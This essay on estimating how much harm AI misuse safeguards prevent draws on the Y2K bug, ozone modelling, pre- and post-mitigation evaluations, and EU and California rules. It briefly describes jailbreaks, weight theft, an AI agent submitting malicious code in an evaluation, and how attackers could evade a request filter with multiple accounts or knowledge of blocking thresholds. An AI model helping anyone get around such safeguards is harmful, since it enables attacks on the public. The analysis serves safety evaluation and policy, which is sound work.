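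These designs don't require anyone to ignore a real warning. But they no longer compare hidden predictions with real outcomes, which is what made the original design convincing. An AI's prediction of the harm that would occur without warnings could be badly wrong, and the usual records of models with mitigations would not reveal the error.

### Places where the response was weaker

Researchers don't have to withhold a warning to estimate the harm it prevented if some people have already ignored it. The year-2000 computer bug is the best-known case. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so engineers feared that the programs would treat 2000 as 1900 and fail. Organisations around the world spent up to $500 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, either because the repairs had worked or because the danger had been small.

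The economist Quiggin (2005) argues in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. Italy's official committee on the bug did not meet until February 1999, and Eastern Europe largely ignored the problem, but neither had serious failures. Small businesses and schools that had done nothing also reopened with few problems. Quiggin rejects the explanation that these countries depended less on computers, because Italy had plenty and less advanced countries relied more on the old software that was supposed to fail. He thinks most organisations should have waited and repaired whatever broke, except in a few critical systems.

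But Italy did prepare for Y2K. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, quotes estimates that Americans spent about $195 per telephone line on the problem in 1999, Italians $97 and Venezuelans $38. According to Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*, claims that the Italian government spent only £1.6 million were misleading, because that sum covered only the running costs of its coordinating body. Comparing the United States with Italy therefore shows roughly what the extra American spending achieved, which seems to have been little, but it can't show what would have happened without the spending common to both countries.

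The countries also affected one another. Thomas, who led international work on the bug at the consultancy Deloitte and so had an interest in defending it, says that early starters paid for tools that later ones used cheaply. In 1996 experts put the cost of repairs at one or two dollars per line of code, but automation eventually cut it to a few cents. Suppliers had also corrected products that they sold everywhere. Quiggin replies that if countries could "piggyback" on American work, Australia should have done the same. This doesn't show that the American work was unnecessary, since some country had to do it first, though it may be good advice for Australia.

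Poor reporting probably made the less prepared countries look better than they were. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, found that 32 countries had reported no incidents on an official international website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. The committee's chairman, Bob Bennett, said that people abroad had been embarrassed to talk about their problems (Deseret News, *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*). Embarrassed officials could hide a faulty payroll system but not a national power cut, so underreporting doesn't explain why the most alarming predictions didn't come true.

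Tests done before 2000 are more useful for estimating the prevented harm than the comparison between countries. Thomas describes a 1997 test in which Chrysler set a factory's clocks forward and the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. When a Swedish nuclear operator ran the same test, its computers shut down the reactor. By late 1999, other tests suggested that about 0.001% of embedded chips would fail, much lower than the 2% to 3% forecast earlier. The Senate committee still judged the spending justified by what people knew in 1998 and early 1999. The evidence suggests that some critical systems needed repair and that many organisations spent heavily on systems they could have fixed later.

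The closest AI equivalent to an unprepared country is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run without the developer's safeguards. Suppose an open-weight model matches a protected model on dangerous-capability tests eight months after the protected one came out. In the open model's first year, investigators trace six serious attacks to it. If attackers would have used the protected model at the same rate had it lacked safeguards, those safeguards prevented or postponed about four attacks in the eight months before the open model matched it. After that, the safeguards achieved much less because attackers could get similar help from the open model.

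The estimate of four could be wrong in either direction. If software companies used the eight months to fix half of the weaknesses that such a model can exploit, the earlier rate might have been twice as high, in which case the safeguards prevented eight attacks. If attackers turned away by several protected models all moved to the open one, six attacks a year is too high an estimate for any single model. Investigators may also miss attacks by people who run a model on their own computers, because the developer has no logs of that use. And two models with the same test scores may not be equally useful to an attacker.

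A rival company's model with weaker safeguards allows the same kind of comparison without the eight-month wait, and the rival usually has logs. But the two companies may have different customers, and attackers can switch between them. Studying releases that others have already chosen to make is acceptable, but releasing a dangerous model to create a comparison would be as bad as hiding the warning.

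### Correcting for which models went unprotected

If developers protect some models and leave others unprotected, using the unprotected ones to estimate the risk without safeguards can be misleading. In *Prediction under interventions*, Keogh and van Geloven (2023) warn against this kind of estimate because people who go without a treatment often differ from those who get it. Keogh and van Geloven correct for this by weighting the untreated cases, as Boyer and colleagues do.

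Suppose evaluators flag 100 models as a moderate concern and 100 as a high concern, and developers leave 80 of the moderate-concern models and 10 of the high-concern models unprotected.

| Concern | Models | Unprotected | Incidents among unprotected | Expected incidents if all were unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 100 | 80 | 4 (5%) | 5 |
| High | 100 | 10 | 3 (30%) | 30 |

The unprotected models had 7 incidents among 90, or 7.8%. That rate understates the risk without safeguards because developers protected most of the dangerous models. The weighted analysis counts each unprotected high-concern model as ten models and each moderate-concern one as 1.25. It estimates that all 200 models would have had 35 incidents without safeguards, or 17.5%. If the 110 protected models had two incidents, the actual total was nine, and the safeguards prevented about 26.

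That figure depends heavily on ten models. With one more incident among them, the estimate of prevented incidents would rise to 35, and with one fewer it would fall to 17. If developers had protected all 100 high-concern models, there would be no unprotected models to reweight.

Keogh and van Geloven also deal with treatment that starts during follow-up, such as a liver transplant. They follow each untreated patient until treatment begins, then stop counting that patient and give more weight to similar patients who are still waiting. An analyst could likewise count a model's first three months, when it had no filter, and drop the model once its developer adds one.

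The weights are wrong if the analyst misjudges how likely each model was to remain unprotected. Boyer and colleagues reduce this risk by combining the weights with a statistical model of the prediction errors. With enough data, the combined method gives the right answer if either the weights or the error model is correct. Neither can correct for unrecorded factors, such as a developer's private doubts about a model.

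Such checks were rare even in medicine. Keogh and van Geloven cite a review that found 13 studies of predictions for a specified treatment, none of which had assessed how accurate the predictions were. AI companies have few dangerous models to compare, but they have many users. If a company introduces a filter in one country a month before another for technical reasons, it can compare thousands of similar accounts with and without the filter. That comparison could measure the filter's effect on common kinds of fraud, but not on an attack that happens once in ten years, because there would almost certainly be no incidents in either country that month.

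### Asking experts about each case

When there are too few cases for statistics, experts can review each one. Elmer and colleagues had experts do this for patients who died after cardiac arrest. For an AI model, the experts might review the test results, the safeguards, the blocked requests and what was known about likely attackers. Each expert would independently estimate the chance of a serious incident if the developer had released the model without safeguards.

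Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a similar process for harms that have never happened. One team writes detailed scenarios, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each one is and what it would cost. American insurers already estimate losses from hypothetical attacks. In a 2024 exercise, the government described a bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, specified the wind speed, and asked insurers what they would have to pay.

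Carpenter and colleagues treat total losses as the sum of the losses from a random number of events, so underwriters have to estimate the frequency and size of each kind of event. They could estimate the harm prevented by pricing every scenario with and without safeguards. If they put the annual chance of a $5 billion attack at 2% without safeguards and 0.4% with them, the safeguards reduce expected losses by $80 million a year, from $100 million to $20 million. Writing out the steps in a scenario can also lower an estimate, because a disaster that sounds plausible in one sentence may turn out to need several unlikely events.

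The Boston trial gives a rare chance to check such judgements. Before the results, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of participants would complete the central tasks without AI and 27% with it. The actual figures were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it. The experts had overestimated both how well novices would do and how much AI would help them. If they made the same mistake when estimating prevented harm, they would give safeguards too much credit.

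One trial can't establish how large a correction to make, or whether experts are also too pessimistic about cyberattacks. A review panel could check its own bias by also assessing some older models that developers later released openly, with the names and outcomes removed. The panel should then give less weight to experts who predict disaster for models that proved harmless. But good estimates for weak older models don't guarantee good estimates for a much stronger one, and a well-read expert will recognise many of the old cases.

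### Simulating the avoided world

Atmospheric scientists have produced perhaps the most convincing estimate of a disaster that people prevented. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to phase them out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world without that agreement.

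NASA's *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer* compares two cases in a computer model of the atmosphere that included chemistry, winds and sunlight. In the "world avoided" case, ozone-depleting substances kept increasing steadily, while in the "projected" case they followed the path expected under regulation. The difference between the two is the estimate of the harm prevented. In the simulated "world avoided", very large amounts of ozone were lost at every latitude by the middle of this century. The losses were worst near the poles, but chemical reactions in the 2050s also destroyed much of the ozone over the tropics, according to the study's summary.

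The simulation left some things out, including the sea-surface warming that the extra CFCs would have caused, as All-geo's *It's official*, a geology blog post, points out. But scientists had confirmed the link between CFCs and ozone loss with laboratory experiments and atmospheric measurements, and the reactions work the same way whether or not governments sign a treaty. The main assumption about human behaviour was how fast emissions would have grown, which researchers could base on emissions in the years before regulation.

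No comparable laws describe what criminals would do with an unprotected AI model. Simulation works well for the parts of the problem that depend on measurable biology or software. Epidemiologists can estimate how far a known disease would spread after its release, and security teams can run an agent repeatedly against a copy of a hospital's network. But a full estimate also requires the number of people who would try and the share who would succeed. If plausibly between one and 100 people would try, and between 0.1% and 1% of them would succeed, the expected number of successful attacks could be anywhere from 0.001 to 1. A better model of how the disease spreads would not narrow that range.

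Simulation is still useful for finding which uncertainty matters most. If doubling the number of attempted attacks changes the estimated harm far more than halving the time to repair a flaw, researchers should study attackers before refining their model of repairs. Simulation also puts nobody at risk. Its main drawback is that a detailed animation can make guesses about behaviour look as reliable as chemistry.

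### Counting blocked attempts

A company that adds safeguards to a public model gets a record of what they stopped. In an invented example, its staff review a year of blocked requests and identify 50 from people who seem serious about causing harm. They judge that each request, if the model had answered it, would have had between a 0.2% and a 2% chance of leading to an incident. The expected number of incidents prevented is then between

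50 × 0.2% = 0.1 and 50 × 2% = 1.

Some of these people would have done as well with other tools. If half of them would have, the safeguards prevented only 0.05 to 0.5 incidents in expectation. With 50 independent requests at 2% each, the expected number of incidents is 1, but the chance of at least one is about 64%.

The company can use an uplift trial to improve on the guess of one half. If a model multiplies people's chance of success by *U*, the share of their successes that they owe to the model is

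1 − 1/*U*.

If the uplift is 2, the safeguards would have prevented 50% of the harm. The Boston trial's estimate of 1.42 gives 30%, and the top of its range, 2.62, gives 62%. At the bottom of the range there is no uplift, so the safeguards would have prevented nothing. These figures assume that the people in the logs resemble the trial's novices and attempt similar tasks, which may not be true of anyone skilled enough to concern the company.

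One person can also send many requests. If five determined users sent ten requests each, and the 0.2% to 2% chance applies to each user rather than to each request, the original range of 0.1 to 1 falls to 0.01 to 0.1. Reviewers may also mistake a novelist or a security researcher for an attacker, which inflates the count. But the logs leave out people whom the filters deterred and people who disguised their requests well enough to get through.

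Near misses offer stronger evidence because they get closer to the harm. If an attacker gets past a filter and uses the model to break into a company, but an employee notices before any damage occurs, investigators can check whether the model's advice worked and how many defences remained. If only one defence remained, and it fails 20% of the time, that incident alone adds 0.2 to the expected harm from similar attempts. In AISI's tests, a software maintainer refused to accept an AI agent's malicious code, which is a near miss of this kind, though it happened during an evaluation and not through a customer's misuse.

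Collecting such records puts nobody at additional risk, as long as the company protects the privacy of legitimate users. The company should also have outsiders review a sample, because its safety staff may prefer a high count and its managers may prefer a low one.

### Making a decision with a wide range

Before relying on any of these estimates, analysts can work out worst-case bounds, the most extreme answers that fit the record, as in the example of the 100 comatose patients. Suppose developers protected 20 flagged models and one of them caused an incident. Without safeguards, anywhere from none to all 20 could have caused incidents. The net effect of the safeguards could therefore range from preventing incidents in 19 models to causing an incident in one.

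Each assumption narrows the bounds and gives critics a specific claim to challenge. If safeguards never cause incidents, the lowest possible number of prevented incidents is zero. If uplift trials and comparisons with open-weight models show that no model had more than a 30% chance of causing an incident without safeguards, the expected total for the 19 models without incidents would have been at most 5.7.

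A wide range may still be enough for a decision. In the blocked-request example, the safeguards prevented an estimated 0.05 to 0.5 incidents in a year. If an incident would cost $10 billion, they prevented between $500 million and $5 billion in losses. If the safeguards cost $200 million a year, they break even at 0.02 incidents prevented, which is below even the lowest estimate. The company can therefore keep them without settling the argument between its evaluators and its director.

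The decision is harder if the lowest estimate is zero, as it would be if the model gave attackers no uplift. Keeping the safeguards could then waste $200 million, while removing them could cost as much as $5 billion in expected harm. If the safeguards prevented either $5 billion in expected harm or none, the company should keep them unless it was at least 96% sure that they prevented none.

This reasoning can justify almost any precaution if nobody has to defend the upper end of the range. An evaluator who changed the 2% chance per request to 20% would make the safeguards look ten times as valuable without any new evidence. The upper figure needs at least as much scrutiny as the lower one, and an uplift trial is often the best way to test it. If the safeguards cost $2 billion a year in lost sales, they would have to prevent 0.2 incidents to be worthwhile. That is within the range of 0.05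 to 0.5, so the company would have good reason to pay for another trial and keep the safeguards on until it had the results.

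## What an evaluation report should say about outcomes that can no longer be observed

A company that reviews its safeguards a year after releasing a model has to judge how dangerous the model would be without them. The incident record can't show this, because the safeguards were on all year. Its evaluators' original report helps only if they tested the model with and without safeguards and kept both results. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that all leading developers should report both.

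### Four combinations of capability and refusal

A pre-mitigation test estimates what attackers could do if they got past the safeguards. They might trick the model into answering (a jailbreak), retrain it through a fine-tuning service, or steal its weights. A post-mitigation test shows how well the safeguards work in the version customers use. The table gives the conclusions Bowen and colleagues draw from each combination of results.

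| | The protected model reliably refuses dangerous requests | The protected model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests without safeguards find no dangerous capability** | The developer can probably release the model safely, even as a download. | Release may be safe, but the developer needs better safeguards before it builds a more capable model. |
| **Tests without safeguards find a dangerous capability** | The developer may be able to offer the model safely on its own servers, if it keeps the weights secure. | The developer should not release the model until it has stronger safeguards. |

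Reporting a model's test results only with safeguards or only without them can mislead readers. If a developer reports only that the model did badly on a weapons test with safeguards, readers can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is refusing to share it. A model that is only refusing might be dangerous if someone stole it, unlike one that lacks the knowledge. If the developer reports only that the model is dangerous without safeguards, readers can't tell whether customers can safely use the version that has them.

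A missing pre-mitigation result causes more trouble as time passes. If a year goes by without incidents, a reader who has only the low post-mitigation score could reasonably conclude that the model was never dangerous. Evaluators can check a pre-mitigation result at any time by repeating the test, whatever the developer did in response to it.

Bowen and colleagues tested their method on four models from 2024. They had no access to unprotected versions, so they measured the models' knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were mild enough for the models to answer almost every time. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests an attacker might make, and kept the 39 that a safety classifier rated unsafe.

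| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen et al., 2025) sets limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, and calls both figures arbitrary. By those limits, OpenAI needed stronger safeguards for GPT-4o, while its priority for o1 was to protect the weights. The knowledge test alone would group o1 with GPT-4o, and the refusal test alone would group it with Claude and Gemini.

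These classifications are sensitive to the chosen limits and the small sample. If the knowledge limit were 80% instead of 60%, none of the four models would count as dangerous. With only 39 requests, a measured compliance rate of 15% is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 30%, so o1's true rate may have been above the 20% limit. The exercise shows why a reader needs both numbers, but it is weak evidence about these particular models.

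A single sound argument that a model is safe may be enough for a decision to release it. Some people who work on safety cases think a developer can stop testing once it has shown either that the model can't do the dangerous thing or that it reliably refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that developers also have to plan for the failure of their safeguards and for more capable models. Developers will also have to decide one day whether to remove the safeguards, and a developer that has tested only refusals has never measured whether it needed them.

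### What developers have reported

Bowen and colleagues reviewed the leading developers' publications in early 2025 and found that only OpenAI had reported detailed results from both before and after mitigation, for o1. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but had not said how often these still refused, or how the versions with mitigations performed. Google had published only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5, and said the model refused more often than earlier ones without giving a rate.

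Developers of open-weight models reported even less. Meta described its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence, which did not make clear which version it had tested. In Meta's cybersecurity tests, models that Meta said had no guardrails still refused some requests. Alibaba gave brief results on refusals, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation for its V3 or R1 models. Outside evaluators mostly tested models with guardrails, perhaps because developers did not give them access to any others.

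Some developers' reports from 2026 are better. Anthropic reported both kinds of result when it tested Claude Opus 5 on influence campaigns. OpenAI reported refusal rates for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6, so readers can see how much of a low biology score is due to refusals.

But OpenAI and Anthropic were already publishing pre-mitigation results in 2025. Their newer reports don't show whether Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have filled the gaps that Bowen and colleagues found.

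### What the rules require

The European Union's code for general-purpose AI is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. Developers that sign it agree to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market. Bowen and colleagues welcomed the second draft, which required developers to compare a model's risk "both with and without safety and security mitigations". The final version, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires a comparison of risks "with safety and security mitigations implemented and with the model fully elicited".

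The final wording is less clear. To elicit a model fully, evaluators have to draw out its abilities at least as skilfully as the attackers they are worried about. A developer could do this by testing a helpful-only version or by having skilled testers try to get around the protected version's safeguards. Another passage favours the helpful-only version, because it instructs developers to give evaluators access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards.

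Developers must also explain in the Model Report why they consider the risk acceptable, and list foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. They must estimate the probability and severity of harm, though a word such as "moderate" is enough. If a serious incident or near miss undermines the explanation, they must update the report. They must also update it every six months for their most capable models, unless the model is unchanged. An unchanged model with safeguards and no recorded serious incidents or near misses could therefore go years without a review. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

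California's SB 53 applies from 1 January 2026 and is the first American law on the safety of the most advanced models, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish "summaries" of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. The section on these summaries does not mention reporting results separately with and without safeguards, so a developer could apparently comply by summarising only tests of the model with safeguards.

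SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, which will publish an anonymised overview every year from 2027. Most of the incidents the law defines are harms that have already happened, so the overview will show some of the cases in which safeguards failed, but not the attempts they blocked.

The most detailed standard is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a voluntary checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up after consulting 23 experts. Developers who follow it have to state which version of the model they tested, which "mitigations and safeguards were active", and whether testers tried to get around them. McCaslin and colleagues consider it ideal to test with and without safeguards, but a developer that did not vary the test conditions can get full credit by explaining why. The checklist also covers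 which results would disprove a conclusion, and whether the developer recorded them in advance.

SB 53's rules on transparency reports don't require developers to identify the outcomes that their own safeguards have made unobservable, or to estimate afterwards how much harm those safeguards prevented. The European code's measures on risk estimates, Model Reports and updates don't require either. STREAM is a standard for describing tests when a model is released, before there are any outcomes to record.

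### The contents of a sound report

A report needs eight entries to remain useful after a developer has responded to it. The table shows them for the running example, with invented details where the earlier account gave none. The evaluators write every entry before release except the estimate of prevented harm, which they add after the first year.

| Entry | The evaluators' report |
|---|---|
| Capability claim and test conditions | The helpful-only version, using standard hacking tools, took control of a sealed copy of a company's network in 8 of 20 attempts. |
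| Predicted outcome | Within a year of release, someone uses the model in an attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, anywhere in the world. |
| Forecast for each condition | 10% if the company releases the model with ordinary monitoring only; 1% if it adds the safeguards; 10% if it adds them and attackers find a reliable way around them. |
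| Mitigations and their measured strength | A filter blocks 97% of dangerous test requests. The company closes an account after three blocked requests. Outside testers found one way around the filter in 200 hours, and the company has fixed it. |
| Unobservable outcomes | What attackers would have done with the unprotected model: unknown. |
| Estimate of prevented harm | 0.05 to 0.5 serious incidents in the first year. |
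| Signs that the warning was wrong | Volunteers with the unprotected model succeed no more than 4% of the time; the company blocks fewer than 20 serious attempts in six months; criminals make no use of a comparable unprotected model within a year of its release. |
| Review and relaxation | The company reviews the safeguards every six months, even if the model has not changed. It does not relax them because of a quiet record alone. |

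**Capability.** Eight successes in 20 attempts is a rate of 40%, but with so few attempts the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. The evaluators' 10% forecast also depends on their estimates of attackers' intentions and the target's defences, but uncertainty about the success rate alone means the forecast could be anywhere from about 5.5% to 15%. They should publish that range and record the model's version and the test conditions so that others can repeat the test.

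The outcome's casualty and damage figures come from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Without a definition, the evaluators and the director could disagree about whether a $20 million fraud counts. The words "anywhere in the world" are needed because a company that counted only attacks on its own customers would miss most of the victims.

An evaluation report should state each forecast percentage alongside the condition it depends on. If that condition is "without safeguards", the report should also say what the company would still do, which here is to keep its ordinary monitoring.

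If a filter blocks 97% of dangerous requests, and each request has an independent 3% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 50 requests has a 78% chance of getting at least one through. Closing the account after three blocked requests reduces that chance to about 9%. An attacker who can open ten accounts gets 30 tries, which raises the chance to 60%. The filter's strength therefore depends heavily on how well the company checks its customers' identities, so the report should describe those checks.

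One answer may not be enough for an attack, and a determined attacker may do better than chance by learning from each refusal. The outside testers' 200 hours of work are useful evidence here because the testers were looking for a way around the filter. The European code also requires developers to consider how likely the safeguards are to weaken, which a single block rate doesn't measure.

Evaluators should report that they don't know what would have happened without safeguards. If they instead record harm avoided or a false alarm, they are assuming that the warning was right or wrong. Either mistake can affect later decisions. The European code, for instance, requires developers to allow a safety margin that takes account of the "historical accuracy of similar assessments".

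Suppose a developer's evaluators have warned about 12 models. The developer added safeguards to ten of them, and none of the ten had an incident in its first year. It released the other two without safeguards, and one of those had an incident in its first year. If the developer treats every warning that wasn't followed by an incident as a false alarm, it will count one good warning out of 12 and probably narrow its safety margin, whereas if it assumes the safeguards prevented an incident in all ten models, it will count 11 and probably widen the margin. It can't know whether those ten models would have had incidents without safeguards, and the remaining two cases are far too few to justify changing the margin in either direction.

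The report should separately list the outcomes that people can still observe. In the running example, these include blocked requests, incidents that happen despite the safeguards, and the results of retesting the model.

**Prevented harm.** The estimate of 0.05 to 0.5 incidents comes from the company's count of blocked requests. As a rough check, the two main forecasts put the risk at 10% without safeguards and 1% with them, so the safeguards should prevent about 0.09 incidents a year, which is near the bottom of the range. If they prevented 0.5, an unprotected model would have had about a 39% chance of causing at least one incident, and the 10% forecast would have been much too low. The report should give both calculations because the gap between them shows how little anyone knows about the people whose requests the filter blocked.

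The evaluators should also list results that would show the warning to be too mild. If the volunteers succeed 80% of the time, for example, the forecast rises to 20%. A year without incidents while safeguards are in place does not belong on either list, since it barely changes the odds.

### When to review and relax safeguards

The company needs a fixed date for review because an incident can reveal that safeguards are too weak, but no comparable event reveals that they are unnecessary. The European code's update rules have the same bias. Apart from the six-monthly update, they require an update only when something has undermined the case that the risk is acceptable, not when the developer discovers that the model is less dangerous than it thought.

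A good reason for relaxing a safeguard rests on evidence that the safeguard itself can't influence. The company might relax its filter if volunteers using the unprotected model did no better than volunteers without the model, in a trial large enough to detect a dangerous difference. It might also do so if software makers had fixed the kinds of flaw that the model exploits. If anyone can download an equally capable model, the filter may no longer prevent much harm, even if the original warning was correct. The company should record which of these reasons it relied on, so that nobody later takes the change as proof that the warning was a false alarm.

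The company should then relax one safeguard at a time and keep logging requests to see what changes. The European code gives an example in which a developer gradually expands access based on its monitoring. For rare but severe harms, though, a good result in a small group proves little. If 1,000 customers use the model without a filter and none misuses it, the true share of misusers could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 people among a million customers. The company would probably also have vetted those first 1,000 customers.

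The company should decide in advance what would make it restore the safeguard, such as a certain number of serious requests in a month. It also needs to be able to do so. The company can switch a filter back on within minutes if the model runs on its own servers, but after publishing the weights it cannot restore safeguards on copies people have downloaded. Publishing the weights should therefore require much stronger evidence than loosening a filter.

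### Two faulty conclusions from a quiet year

At the end of the year, the company's director might sum up its record as "No misuse occurred, so the risk was low." A year with no detected misuse does suggest that the risk was fairly low with the safeguards on. But readers are likely to think the sentence describes the model itself, and may decide that the safeguards are a waste of money. The director would also be claiming that no misuse occurred, when the company knows only that it found none. It can't see what people do with the model's answers after they log off.

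The evaluators forecast a 90% chance of no misuse even if the filter did nothing, so the absence of misuse doesn't show that the filter worked. The manager in charge of the filter might still prefer the report to say "No misuse occurred, so the safeguards worked." If the company accepts that claim, it may keep paying for a useless filter, or rely on it when it releases a more dangerous model.

The evidence supports a more modest statement: "We know of no serious incident in the model's first year. We expected none with the safeguards on, whether or not the model needed them, and we do not know what would have happened without them." The company can credit the safeguards with preventing harm only if it has other evidence, for example if the filter blocked a request from someone whom the police later caught preparing an attack.

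Careless wording could also have legal consequences. SB 53 forbids a developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk. The director's sentence is about the risk, and the manager's is about how the company managed it. Neither would necessarily be illegal, because the law exempts statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances. But a sentence will be harder to defend as reasonable if the company's own evaluators wrote "unknown" in their report.

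### Objections to fuller reports

To keep sensitive details from attackers, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them only to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and including a statement from that body in the public report. Several developers already share many details of their evaluations with outside organisations, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). Bowen and colleagues would accept a public report that states only whether the model crossed a threshold, not its scores, as long as a government institute receives the full results. SB 53 allows developers to remove sensitive information, but they must describe what kind they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

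In the running example, the company could publish most of the eight entries. An attacker gains very little from reading that the outcome without safeguards is unknown or that the next review is in June. The company should share the rule about three blocked requests and the exact block rate only with the outside reviewer. An attacker who knew the rule could stop after two blocked requests and open a new account.

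Some developers train a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests at the same time, so there is no earlier version without refusals. They have to build a helpful-only version specially, and thieves may want to steal it. Bowen and colleagues think that strict security and limited access can deal with this risk. The extra training can also damage the model. McCaslin and colleagues note that in two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests of o1, the protected version scored higher than the unprotected one. Evaluators should therefore report both scores and base their estimate of the model's ability on the higher one.

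The problem is harder when a developer has filtered dangerous material out of the training data, because no version of that model ever had the knowledge. To measure what the filtering achieved, the developer would have to train a second model on unfiltered data, which is very expensive for a large model. It could instead train two much smaller models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and report the difference as a rough guide. Otherwise, the report should say that "without safeguards" means without refusals and filters on the finished model, and that nobody has measured the effect of filtering the training data.

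Capability tests can understate the danger, and so can safeguard tests, because a new jailbreak may defeat a safeguard that passed. Bowen and colleagues recommend treating both results as lower bounds on the danger and leaving a margin for error. That works for each result separately, but not for the difference between them, which a reader needs to estimate prevented harm.

Suppose an attack succeeds in 40% of tests without safeguards and 2% with them, so the safeguards appear to lower the success rate by 38 percentage points. If better tools would raise the rate without safeguards to 60% and leave the rate with them at 2%, the safeguards lower it by 58 points. If a new jailbreak would also raise the rate with safeguards to 30%, they lower it by only 30 points. The measured difference can therefore be too high or too low, so a developer should not present it as a cautious estimate.

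A developer could complete all eight entries and still reach a conclusion that its tests don't justify. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests or of the developer's interpretation. A standard format may even make a poor evaluation look more trustworthy than it is, but it also makes the weakness easier to find. The European code goes further by requiring developers to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can see what the model did.

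STREAM also asks whether the report describes any notable disagreement about how to interpret the results. In the running example, the report should include both the director's 0.1% estimate of the annual risk without safeguards and the evaluators' 10%, with the reasons for each. If the director accepts the evaluators' estimates of a 50% chance that a capable group tries and a 50% chance that the defences fail, a total of 0.1% implies only a 0.4% chance that the model would get such a group past the technical obstacles, compared with the evaluators' 40%. A trial with a few dozen volunteers could show which estimate is closer.
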